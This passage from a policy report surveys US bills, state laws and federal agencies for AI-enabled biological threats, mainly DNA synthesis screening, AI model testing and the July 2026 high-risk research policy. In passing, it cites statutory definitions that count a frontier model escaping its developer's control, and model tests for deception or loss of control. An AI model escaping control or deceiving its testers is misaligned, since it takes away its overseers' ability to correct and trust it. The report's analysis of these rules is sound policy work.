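| S. 4069 / H.R. 7907 (2026) | Young; Khanna | Standards for AI-ready biological data | No committee vote by August 2026 |
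| S. 4363 (2026) | Kaine | Assessment of risks from engineering biology | No committee vote by August 2026 |

### Bills to study the risk

In July 2023, Anna Eshoo followed her 2022 letter to the White House with H.R. 4704, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, co-sponsored by Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. The bill would have required the health department's emergency preparedness office to assess whether existing defences could cope with AI-enabled threats. It would also have required the government to identify dangerous capability thresholds and examine safeguards, including DNA screening, data controls and the way developers release models. Anthropic voluntarily published its own thresholds two months later.

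S. 501, from the next Congress, would have the health department write a national strategy for AI-related threats to public health. The strategy would cover both the misuse of AI and its use in disease surveillance and emergency response.

Neither bill reached a committee vote, although studies cost little and few people object to them. The studies are also less needed now, because the National Academies, UK AISI and private evaluators have since done much of the work. Crenshaw was still raising the subject in December 2025, when he asked at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and biosecurity how AI could help companies and researchers spot biosecurity risks, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

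### Voluntary standards for screening

Members of Congress proposed two approaches to DNA screening in July 2023. S. 2356, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd, would have had the health department update and formalize its voluntary guidance, which might have led to enforceable standards later. Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey's bill, H.R. 4702 in the House and S. 2400 in the Senate, would have regulated suppliers directly by requiring them to screen sequences, verify customers and keep records. Eshoo and Markey, both Democrats, found no Republican to lead the bill with them.

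In 2024, Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick proposed a narrower bill, H.R. 9194, which would have had NIST develop technical standards and reference data for testing screening software. McCormick revived the idea with Andrea Salinas in April 2025 as H.R. 3029. House leaders brought *H.R. 3029* (2026) to the floor under suspension of the rules, a procedure they usually reserve for bills with little opposition because it limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority.

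The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST do measurement research and convene companies and public bodies to write voluntary standards. Supporters present the voluntary approach as an advantage, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee promises stronger biosecurity "without new federal mandates" in *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill reached the Senate on 21 July 2026 and would provide $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

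A supplier that skips screening today could keep doing so under H.R. 3029. The most useful part of the bill may be its $25 million over five years, because the White House has since given NIST much of the same work without guaranteeing funds for it.

### What S. 3741 would require

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The rules would cover foreign suppliers with American customers. They would also cover orders from privately funded companies, which current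 White House policy leaves out.

The Commerce Department would keep a list of sequences of concern and could quickly add new ones provisionally. Suppliers would screen orders against the list and check that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose. The department would set up audits and adversarial tests at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Anyone who receives federal funds, for life sciences or anything else, could buy only from suppliers that comply.

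The bill also deals with the split orders that worry Esvelt. Suppliers would send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that can recognise pieces that belong together. The system would have to protect customers' privacy.

Several provisions limit the burden. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. Suppliers could ask the government for help with ambiguous results. The Commerce Department would have to review its rules at least every two years.

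The Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. The European Union's proposed maximum of 5% of global revenue would be higher for any supplier with annual revenue above $15 million. But an American court could also order a supplier to stop, and a supplier that lost its approved status would lose every federally funded customer, which would probably hurt a large supplier more than the damages.

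S. 3741 contains no explicit duty to keep records of orders, although audits would be difficult without them, and no general duty to report suspicious customers to the FBI. It would replace earlier federal guidance only where that guidance is voluntary, so it is uncertain how the bill would affect the White House policy of November 2026, which binds researchers through their funding. The enforcement clause also mistakenly refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. Committees routinely fix such problems in markup, but S. 3741 had not had one by August.

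Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's endorsers. A compulsory rule would ease the free-rider problem for suppliers that already screen. Another endorser, Aclid, sells screening services and would gain customers.

### The House bill and a possible merger

The first House bill in that Congress to require screening came on 31 August 2026, seven months after Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in the Senate. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), the House bill is meant to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and S. 3741 is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

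NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. Like S. 3741, its outline for the merged bill would have the Commerce Department write the rules within a year and review them every two years, and would apply the rules to resellers and machine makers as well as DNA suppliers.

S. 3741 covers sales to people in the United States, so an American supplier could still ship unscreened DNA abroad, subject to export controls. NTI wants the law to cover foreign sales too. The title of H.R. 10197 mentions foreign commerce, but Congress often uses that phrase just to invoke its constitutional power over trade, so the title alone does not show whether the bill covers exports.

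The two proposals also give NIST somewhat different jobs. S. 3741 would have NIST evaluate screening methods and support the Commerce Department's checks on suppliers. NTI wants NIST to verify the screeners themselves, including with AI-designed sequences. NIST is already taking on that job for federally funded research, and NTI's proposal would extend it to the whole market.

### The open letter of June 2026

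In an open letter on 4 June 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and policy experts called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, and the Institute for Progress organised the letter. According to FAI, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Leaders of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which sell synthetic DNA, also signed.

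Some of the other signatories are more surprising. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and has spent years criticising technology companies. Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School both signed the letter, though they took opposite sides in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models.

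They could agree partly because the case for screening predates the argument about AI. The signatories write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", so someone who doubts that chatbots help attackers can still want DNA suppliers to know their customers. They describe the evidence about present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" and base their case on the trend. S. 3741 never mentions artificial intelligence, though it refers to the growing ability to design new sequences.

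Screening also places no limits on AI models or on who can download them, because it checks a design at the point where it becomes physical material. People who favour open release can therefore support it, and people who want strict rules for AI can support it as an additional protection.

Another, less flattering explanation is that the chief executives of AI developers could sign the letter at almost no cost to their companies, because it proposes no obligations for them. Suppliers and their customers would pay for the screening. Altman's and Amodei's signatures are therefore good evidence that they support screening, but they don't show much about what the two would accept in a law about their own models.

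Some public accounts were more alarming than the letter, in which the signatories wrote only that there was a real possibility that knowledge barriers would erode. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, continues with a warning that AI is making it "too easy" to create bioweapons. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president and a former Secretary of the Army, also made a stronger claim when explaining why she signed, arguing that AI and DNA synthesis together can "meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse".

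Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and hoped the letter would help S. 3741 pass. Later that month Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, cited the letter in his own letter to the White House science office. He warned that some suppliers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

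### Bills to test AI models

Bills about AI models themselves have less support from the industry, although several cite biological weapons as a reason to act. In 2024, Mitt Romney and other senators proposed the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers of frontier models would have submitted test results before release, and the office could have blocked a release over chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks.

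The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would make the Department of Energy responsible for evaluating AI models. Its sponsors are Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Developers would have to supply the information needed for the evaluations, which would cover loss of control, theft of models and weak safeguards as well as help with biological weapons. The department's laboratories have long experience with classified weapons work, so it may be better suited than the Commerce Department to run the most sensitive tests. But Commerce already houses CAISI, which has agreements with the main developers.

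S. 3952 is a milder bill that, according to the Congressional Research Service, would have NIST establish standards and evaluation tools to support AI research and promote innovation, with measures to guard against the use of AI in developing chemical and biological threats. An earlier bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. A committee marked it up in the previous Congress, but it did not get a floor vote.

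All these bills would help AI safety more directly than DNA screening does, because tests for biological misuse can be combined with tests for deception or loss of control. They would also affect companies with much more money at stake than DNA suppliers. The contrast with screening suggests that agreement about the biological danger does not easily lead to agreement about rules for AI.

### Data and biodefence assessments

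Two more bills address AI and biosecurity from the biology side. S. 4069, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, would direct NIST to write the data standards proposed by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), and some federally funded projects would have to meet them. NSCEB (2026) endorsed both this bill and S. 3741 because it holds that discovery and responsibility both matter.

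The two endorsements could pull in different directions, because better data could also help AI tools design sequences that a screener might miss.

Tim Kaine's S. 4363, the Engineering Biology Readiness Act, would have federal agencies examine deliberate misuse and accidental release, then recommend changes to laws, research priorities and funding. Unlike Eshoo's 2023 bill, it starts from engineering biology rather than AI, so the assessment could include risks unrelated to AI.

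### State laws on catastrophic AI harm

States have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier AI. California's legislature passed its first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test for catastrophic misuse and be able to shut the model down. The Belfer Center explains that a developer who skipped the required tests would have been presumed at fault if a disaster followed, while one who had maintained an adequate protocol in good faith could have contested liability.

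In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law than SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain conduct by a frontier model, such as giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping the developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks.

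New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition but a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

These laws put biological weapons and loss of control in the same legal definition, which gives the merger of the two fields a basis in statute. But they rely heavily on developers' own rules and do not set a common threshold for biological capability. SB 53 also uses the 10²⁶-operation training threshold and, unlike Biden's revoked order, sets no lower one for biological models.

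Some members of Congress want to override state AI laws. H.R. 5388 would temporarily suspend some of these laws while the federal government develops its own framework. Markey and others have introduced S. 3557 to block federal money for efforts to override state laws. Biological risk is only a small part of this dispute, but the outcome of the dispute could decide whether the state definitions survive.

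### State screening bills

States have also taken up DNA screening. A 2022 California law covers gene synthesis purchases at the state's two public university systems, and the University of California issued purchasing guidance the following April. In February 2026, Assemblymember Marc Berman proposed much broader requirements in Assembly Bill 1864.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a screening bill in January 2025. A state senate bill followed in February 2026. BillTrack50's *NY S09279* (2026) describes rules that the state health department would write for DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis equipment, including requirements to identify dangerous sequences and keep records.

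State laws could pressure Congress to act, because suppliers would rather follow one rule than several. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a signatory of the open letter gives California credit but prefers a single federal standard. The letter encourages states to base any requirements on existing federal and industry guidelines, so that suppliers do not face conflicting laws. An attacker could still order from a supplier in a state without a law, although a rule in a market as large as California's would probably change practice elsewhere.

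### Why no federal mandate had passed

Mehta and Hopkins blame congressional gridlock and disputes between committees, which can stop even bipartisan bills. The screening bills fit that account because they involved three committees, none of which could produce a law alone. The House Science Committee handled voluntary standards, the Energy and Commerce Committee received the later House bill, and Cotton and Klobuchar's bill needed a third committee in the Senate.

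H.R. 10197 also came at a bad time. The midterm elections were two months away. The House had already passed a voluntary measure, so members could support biosecurity without voting for a mandate. The White House was more than a year late with its own screening policy, which gave cautious legislators a reason to wait.

Open opposition seems to have mattered less, at least among the large suppliers. Smaller suppliers have more reason to worry about regulation. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could entrench big companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Cheap screening services and public NIST standards would reduce that danger.

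### Prospects in the 120th Congress

Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them and committees will have to start again. NTI wants Congress to enact a merged screening bill early in the new term.

Supporters of a law will start from a better position than in 2023. They have bills from both chambers, and a White House policy already commits NIST to writing standards. Many suppliers will be preparing to meet those standards by October 2027 anyway, so extending them to private customers should cost less than building a system from nothing. But if the White House policy succeeds, it could also make a law less likely, because members of Congress may decide that the problem is mostly solved. The Congressional Research Service lists leaving the matter to the executive branch as one of Congress's options.

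Screening could pass by itself or as part of a larger bill. The annual defence act would be a natural choice because it has carried many of the biotechnology commission's proposals. A general AI bill would be riskier, because screening could get stuck in the argument over state laws. Biden's screening rules suffered in a similar way when Trump repealed Biden's AI order. Even if Congress passed S. 3741 in its present form as soon as March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until March 2028 to write the rules.

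## Which US agencies answer for AI-enabled biological threats

Until Congress passes a screening law, the federal government must address AI-enabled biological threats with powers it acquired mostly for other purposes. About a dozen departments and White House offices hold those powers, and none leads the rest. The legal basis of each power determines whom it binds and for how long. A statute binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it, an executive order directs federal agencies until a president revokes it, and a funding condition binds only those who take the money.

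### Who holds which power

| Body | What it can do | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) and Agriculture | Register and inspect laboratories that hold select agents | Statute | Covers only listed agents and toxins |
| Federal research funders | Refuse or withdraw money over dangerous experiments or unscreened DNA | Funding conditions under executive policy | No hold on laboratories without federal money |
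| NIST and CAISI | Write standards and test AI models | Statute for NIST, voluntary agreements for CAISI's tests | Cannot compel AI developers |
| Commerce Department export controls | License exports of listed pathogens, genetic material and equipment | Statute | Most sales within the United States fall outside them |
| Energy Department laboratories | Supply weapons expertise and testing | Statutory mission | No power over private laboratories or AI companies |
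| Homeland Security | Detect releases and assess threats | Statutory mission | Little power to prevent a release |
| Defense Department | Protect troops and develop vaccines and treatments | Statutory mission | Does not regulate civilian laboratories |
| FBI | Investigate suspected biological weapons crimes | Criminal statutes | Often depends on a tip |
| Intelligence agencies | Track foreign weapons programmes | Statute and executive orders | Limited role inside the United States |
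| White House science, security and pandemic offices | Set policy and coordinate agencies | Mostly presidential authority, with statutes behind the science and pandemic offices | Influence depends on the president |

The select agent rules are the strongest of these powers. Under a 2002 law, anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin must register with HHS or the Agriculture Department, and the FBI vets the people who will have access. Private laboratories must also comply. But the rules apply only to listed agents, and an AI tool might one day help someone design one that isn't listed. Federal policies with broader definitions of dangerous research apply only to institutions that take federal money.

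Some bodies in the table contribute knowledge or equipment but have little authority over anyone. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants credited the national security laboratories with connecting government and industry. At the Pentagon, a former health official who led the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine programme is involved in using AI to speed up defences against pandemics and biological warfare. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says part of this work involves analysing billions of small changes to antibodies.

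### A worrying user orders DNA

Suppose an AI company bans a user for repeatedly asking how to make a virus more dangerous. A few weeks later, the same person orders DNA for a small laboratory with only private funding.

An AI company could report a suspicious customer to the FBI, but no federal statute requires it to. The FBI could investigate because federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt to do so, though alarming questions alone may not prove intent. CAISI's voluntary agreements cover model testing and give it no authority over how a company handles such a customer.

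Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, does not fill this gap. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes benchmarks for hacking ability but does not mention biology. The first tasks that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists concern the security of government computer systems. The order's section on frontier models (Federal Register, 2026) assigns work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new testing might build on CAISI's evaluations, but Axios' *AI+ Government* found that the order gave CAISI no role. A Commerce Department spokesperson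 declined to explain why.

In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). It began work that month and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But Trump did not say what powers it would have when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A presidential task force cannot by itself create a legal duty for private companies, and it is unclear whether one suspicious biology user would count as an incident.

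The next step is the order for DNA, which the White House screening policy of November 2026 does not cover because no federal money is involved. The supplier may therefore legally fill it without screening. If the supplier does screen the order and becomes worried, it can also call the FBI. The Commerce Department has authority if the material is leaving the country and needs an export licence. HHS or the Agriculture Department has authority if the material counts as a select agent, which only some sequences do.

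The two companies also have no regular way to share information. The AI company has seen the questions but not the order, and the supplier sees what looks like an ordinary new customer. The FBI could connect the questions to the order only if both companies chose to report. Panjabi proposes an attempt to order an AI-generated sequence of concern as one trigger for government action, but in this case no agency could be sure of learning about the attempt.

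The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants NIST to designate a third party to receive reports of split orders and other suspicious behaviour. That would help DNA suppliers see what their competitors have seen. Adding reports from AI companies would help more against AI-enabled threats, but it would need strict privacy rules, because many people who ask alarming questions about viruses are students, novelists or virologists.

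Once the DNA arrives, federal authority depends on what the laboratory makes. A scientist who makes a listed agent without registering breaks the law, but altering a virus that isn't on the list may not require any federal agency's approval.

Many more agencies could act after a release than before it, so federal authority is weakest at the stages when the scientist would be easiest to stop. After a release, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would help states investigate the outbreak, the FBI would look for a culprit and HHS would organise the medical response. Homeland Security might detect the release through BioWatch, a network of air sensors set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks. *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs et al., 2026) says the government last updated BioWatch in 2011 and calls for retiring it. Homeland Security's science officials say that emerging technologies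 are forcing them to rethink detection (Graham, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, 2026).

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work that could make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting a vaccine, and could seriously damage society. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health calls it the first explicit government-wide prohibition. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" or by foreign institutions and individuals on a government list.

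Scientists who want federal funding must state in writing whether their project might qualify as dangerous. If it might, a committee at their institution with at least five expert members helps them assess the risks and benefits. A single independent federal body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and recommends whether to fund it. This body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work posed no such danger. If a funded experiment unexpectedly qualifies as dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

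All this depends on the government's power to set conditions on its funding. Institutions that take federal life sciences funding must also report their privately funded work of this kind once a year, which gives officials some view of private research. But the policy only "strongly encourage[s]" laboratories with no federal funding to set up similar oversight. Failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later, which does not deter a laboratory that never intends to apply. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

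Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves an entity of concern, so a federally funded team may build a model that designs new viruses and use it to design one. The policy applies once the team proposes to make that virus in a laboratory, if doing so would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research.

The exemption is reasonable in that most computational biology is harmless, many AI-generated designs would not work, and a physical experiment is easier to inspect than a calculation. But it relies on the rules covering whoever makes the agent. A funded team could publish a design that a privately funded laboratory then builds, and the policy would prohibit neither step. The policy itself lists an "information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of knowledge, among the consequences that make research dangerous, and that is hard to reconcile with a general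 exemption for designs.

OSTP, the White House science office, will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents this as the alternative to a funding ban. The group could warn early about a dangerous tool, but the policy gives it no power to restrict one.

Scientists have objected more to the rules for laboratory work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The wording is vague partly because the rules replaced a list with a definition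 based on risk. That definition can cover new agents, which is useful if AI starts producing them, but it requires scientists to predict how dangerous their results will be.

The timetable is also confusing, because one passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

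### Offices that closed and reopened

While the White House was writing these policies, the government was losing many of the people who would normally coordinate them. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would dissolve the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and planned to move its functions to other parts of her office. The center had led intelligence work on the spread of weapons of mass destruction since 2004, and Congress had added biosecurity to its name in an intelligence act for fiscal year 2022. Six months after Gabbard's announcement, Friedrichs and his co-signatories urged the government to re-establish a biological unit within the office, so they evidently considered the transfer inadequate.

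The White House pandemic office had an even stronger legal foundation, because Congress established it in 2022 as the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Congress had not repealed the law, but the office's staff fell from about 20 under Biden to none under Trump, according to Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook*, a digest of a press article. The Jerusalem Post reported that the administration revived the office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

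The administration also shut a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up parts of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. Former officials told the Washington Post that a small, changing group had filled in at the White House. The group included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time RAND employee, two CIA staff members with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor.

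The administration's defenders dispute the picture of neglect. In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, Robert O'Brien blames Biden for underfunding preparedness and points out that Trump ordered the National Security Council to strengthen biosecurity on the first day of his second term. O'Brien was Trump's national security adviser, so he is hardly neutral. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* makes the better argument that a separate pandemic office had split pandemic planning from other biodefence, so moving that work into the National Security Council was not necessarily a decline. However, it also concludes that the staff cuts left too few officials to do the work. That seems fair, since merging two teams can help only if enough people remain.

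By August 2026 the White House was rebuilding, with a new initiative that involved its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of Politico's reporting. OpenAI was trying to give officials access to Rosalind, a version of GPT for biological defence. A White House official said the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" and called the Biden-era screening policy inadequate, but did not address the staffing changes.

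Fear of AI seems to have helped bring back this attention, which is a gain for biosecurity. But cyber and intelligence officials handle much of the new activity, and its structure keeps changing. The June order gave CISA a role in securing frontier models, yet *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force Trump announced four months later did not include the agency. Such a body could easily leave out biology specialists too.

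### Proposals for putting someone in charge

Reformers disagree about whether the main problem is that powers are scattered across agencies or that no agency has the powers needed. In the case above, better coordination would help the FBI connect the two reports, but it would not require anyone to file a report or screen the order.

The quickest reform would be to strengthen leadership at the White House. The Atlantic Council wants the national security adviser to lead biodefence with a larger staff. Friedrichs et al. propose an Office of Biopreparedness within the National Security Council that could also combine the agencies' budget plans. Paul Friedrichs ran the pandemic office under Biden, so he knows how little a coordinator can do without influence over budgets. A president could make most of these changes without waiting for Congress, and only the White House can easily bring intelligence,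 health and military agencies together.

The next president could undo them just as quickly. Trump closed the National Security Council's biosecurity office in his first term, Biden reopened it, and Trump's second administration cut it back. Participants at the Livermore workshop said White House interest had repeatedly risen and fallen over nearly 30 years and six administrations. According to Friedrichs et al., every administration since 1996 has published a biological strategy or plan, but none has been able to carry one out in full.

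The Belfer Center instead proposes a dedicated biosecurity team at HHS to coordinate other agencies. HHS has the medical expertise and already shares responsibility for select agents. But a team in one department would struggle to direct the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and HHS pays for much of the research it would oversee.

Friedrichs et al. support the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's recommendation for a unit in the Commerce Department. They want the unit to monitor compliance, collect reports of accidents and security incidents, train specialists and stop irresponsible research. Commerce is a logical place for work that joins AI and biology, because it already contains NIST, CAISI and the export control office. It could also write the DNA screening rules that S. 3741 proposes. However, Commerce exists largely to promote American business, so a regulator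 there might be lenient with a valuable industry. The experienced laboratory inspectors work for HHS and the Agriculture Department, so Commerce would have to take over those inspectors or hire its own.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), Sam Weiss Evans proposes a single agency for biosafety, biosecurity and responsible research. He argues that the government waits for a failure, then uses whatever tool is at hand and gives the job to whichever agency is convenient. As a result, responsibilities are scattered across dozens of agencies, each looking only for problems its existing tools can address. He thinks a single agency could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades, and tested a no-fault system for reporting suspicious orders within two years.

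The diagnosis is persuasive, but the 18-month estimate is optimistic. A new agency might have chosen voluntary guidance, as officials did after 2006, and it would have needed a law to regulate private buyers. Creating an agency would also take years and disrupt the offices it absorbed, when experts are already scarce. Section 6 of S. 3741 is a cautious start, requiring the White House to identify gaps, look for functions to consolidate and write an implementation plan.

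Some experts may doubt that the threat justifies such a large reorganisation. Participants at the Livermore workshop expected bioterrorism to remain relatively rare, because groups with enough resources mostly prefer other weapons, and the few apocalyptic groups that might want biological weapons are usually too small to make them. But the agency Evans wants would also deal with laboratory accidents, so its value does not depend entirely on bioterrorism.

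Giving CAISI wider powers would address the AI company's part of the case. The Belfer Center's plan would require testing and incident reporting for AI models and automated laboratories above set levels of computing power and biological capability. CAISI or a similar body would set the standards. Developers would also have to watch for misuse after release. Companies that accepted independent audits and other safeguards could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. CAISI could build on its existing agreements with the main American developers.

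But CAISI borrows much of its biological expertise from other agencies and, as a standards body, has little experience punishing companies. The Belfer Center acknowledges that regulation often carries compliance costs. CAISI would still have no authority over DNA suppliers or private laboratories, for which the Belfer Center separately recommends compulsory screening, safety requirements for all laboratories and a single statute on high-risk research.

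Congress could combine several of these ideas, but it should probably create the missing powers before reorganising the agencies. Requiring suppliers to screen private DNA orders would be useful even if HHS, Commerce and the FBI kept dividing the work awkwardly, while a new lead agency without the power to require screening would still have to ask suppliers to cooperate.

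## Whether attention to AI draws effort from general biological defences

DNA order screening and tests of AI models are meant to stop an attack before it starts. Unlike general biological defences, they don't help once a disease is spreading. According to 王, part of Gigi Gronvall's complaint about the White House screening policy was that vaccines and hospitals also need more money.

A stronger objection is that attention to AI takes resources away from these defences. In full, the argument runs:

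1. Money, specialists and political attention for biosecurity are limited.
2. Measures aimed at AI compete for them with general biological defences.
3. General defences reduce harm whether or not AI helps attackers.
4. Therefore attention to AI can leave people less safe.

Measures aimed at AI also prevent some harm, so diverting effort to them from general biological defences makes people less safe only if that effort would have prevented more harm when spent on those defences.

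In an example with invented numbers, outbreaks unrelated to AI cause 90 units of expected harm a year and AI-assisted attacks add 10. For the same money, a government can cut the harm from all outbreaks by a tenth or the harm from AI-assisted attacks by half. The general defence prevents 10 units of harm and the AI measure prevents 5. If AI-assisted attacks add 40 units instead, the general defence prevents 13 and the AI measure prevents 20. The two prevent equal harm when AI-assisted attacks add 22.5 units. Two people can therefore accept all three numbered premises and still reach different conclusions because they disagree about how much AI helps attackers.

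### Scarce money and scarcer people

Biosecurity work is short of money. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, report that the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million. SecureBio built a laboratory that can process more than 80 samples a week in its search for new pathogens, but ran it well below capacity because sequencing supplies cost too much.

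However, total funding is not fixed. Donors who worry about AI may give money to biosecurity that they would never otherwise have spent on it. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation best known for its AI safety courses, now offers grants to people who want to build defences against pandemics. Scharfman and Strahle, who work with BlueDot, expect large new waves of philanthropic funding for this work.

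Competition between AI work and general biological defences is more plausible for staff than for money, because specialists are harder to add quickly. A virologist who spends the week testing a chatbot cannot spend it on air disinfection, and training a replacement takes years.

### How general the defences are

Some general defences could miss an engineered pathogen. The Belfer Center cites studies in which wastewater tests detected the COVID-19 virus four to seven days before a surge in cases. An engineered virus could also show up in sewage, but the national wastewater system and BioWatch, the network of air sensors, mainly test for known pathogens. An attacker might alter an agent so that these tests miss it. BioWatch's process also takes 12 to 36 hours, and it played no part in detecting COVID-19.

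Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect pathogens that no one thought to look for. It costs much more than the usual tests, but the possibility of AI-designed pathogens is a good reason to pay the difference. The sequencing would also catch unfamiliar natural diseases.

Other defences have different limits. Clean air and masks reduce the spread of any airborne disease but do nothing about poisoned food. Detection achieves little unless officials can act on it. South Korea and the United States both found their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. By mid-February South Korea was running about 20,000 tests a day, because it had already arranged emergency approval for new tests. American laboratories had the same technology but had to wait for permission to use their own tests on patients.

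### The cuts since 2025

The strongest apparent evidence that attention to AI has drawn effort from general defences is that the US government cut those defences while expanding its policy on AI and biology. In May 2025 the health department, HHS, revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS (2025) announced it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds medical defences against biological threats. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new pathogen unusually fast, so these cuts affected one of the main general defences.

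The August decision covered 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). They included a Moderna bird flu vaccine, so the May and August figures may overlap. Together the cuts total between $600 million and $1.1 billion.

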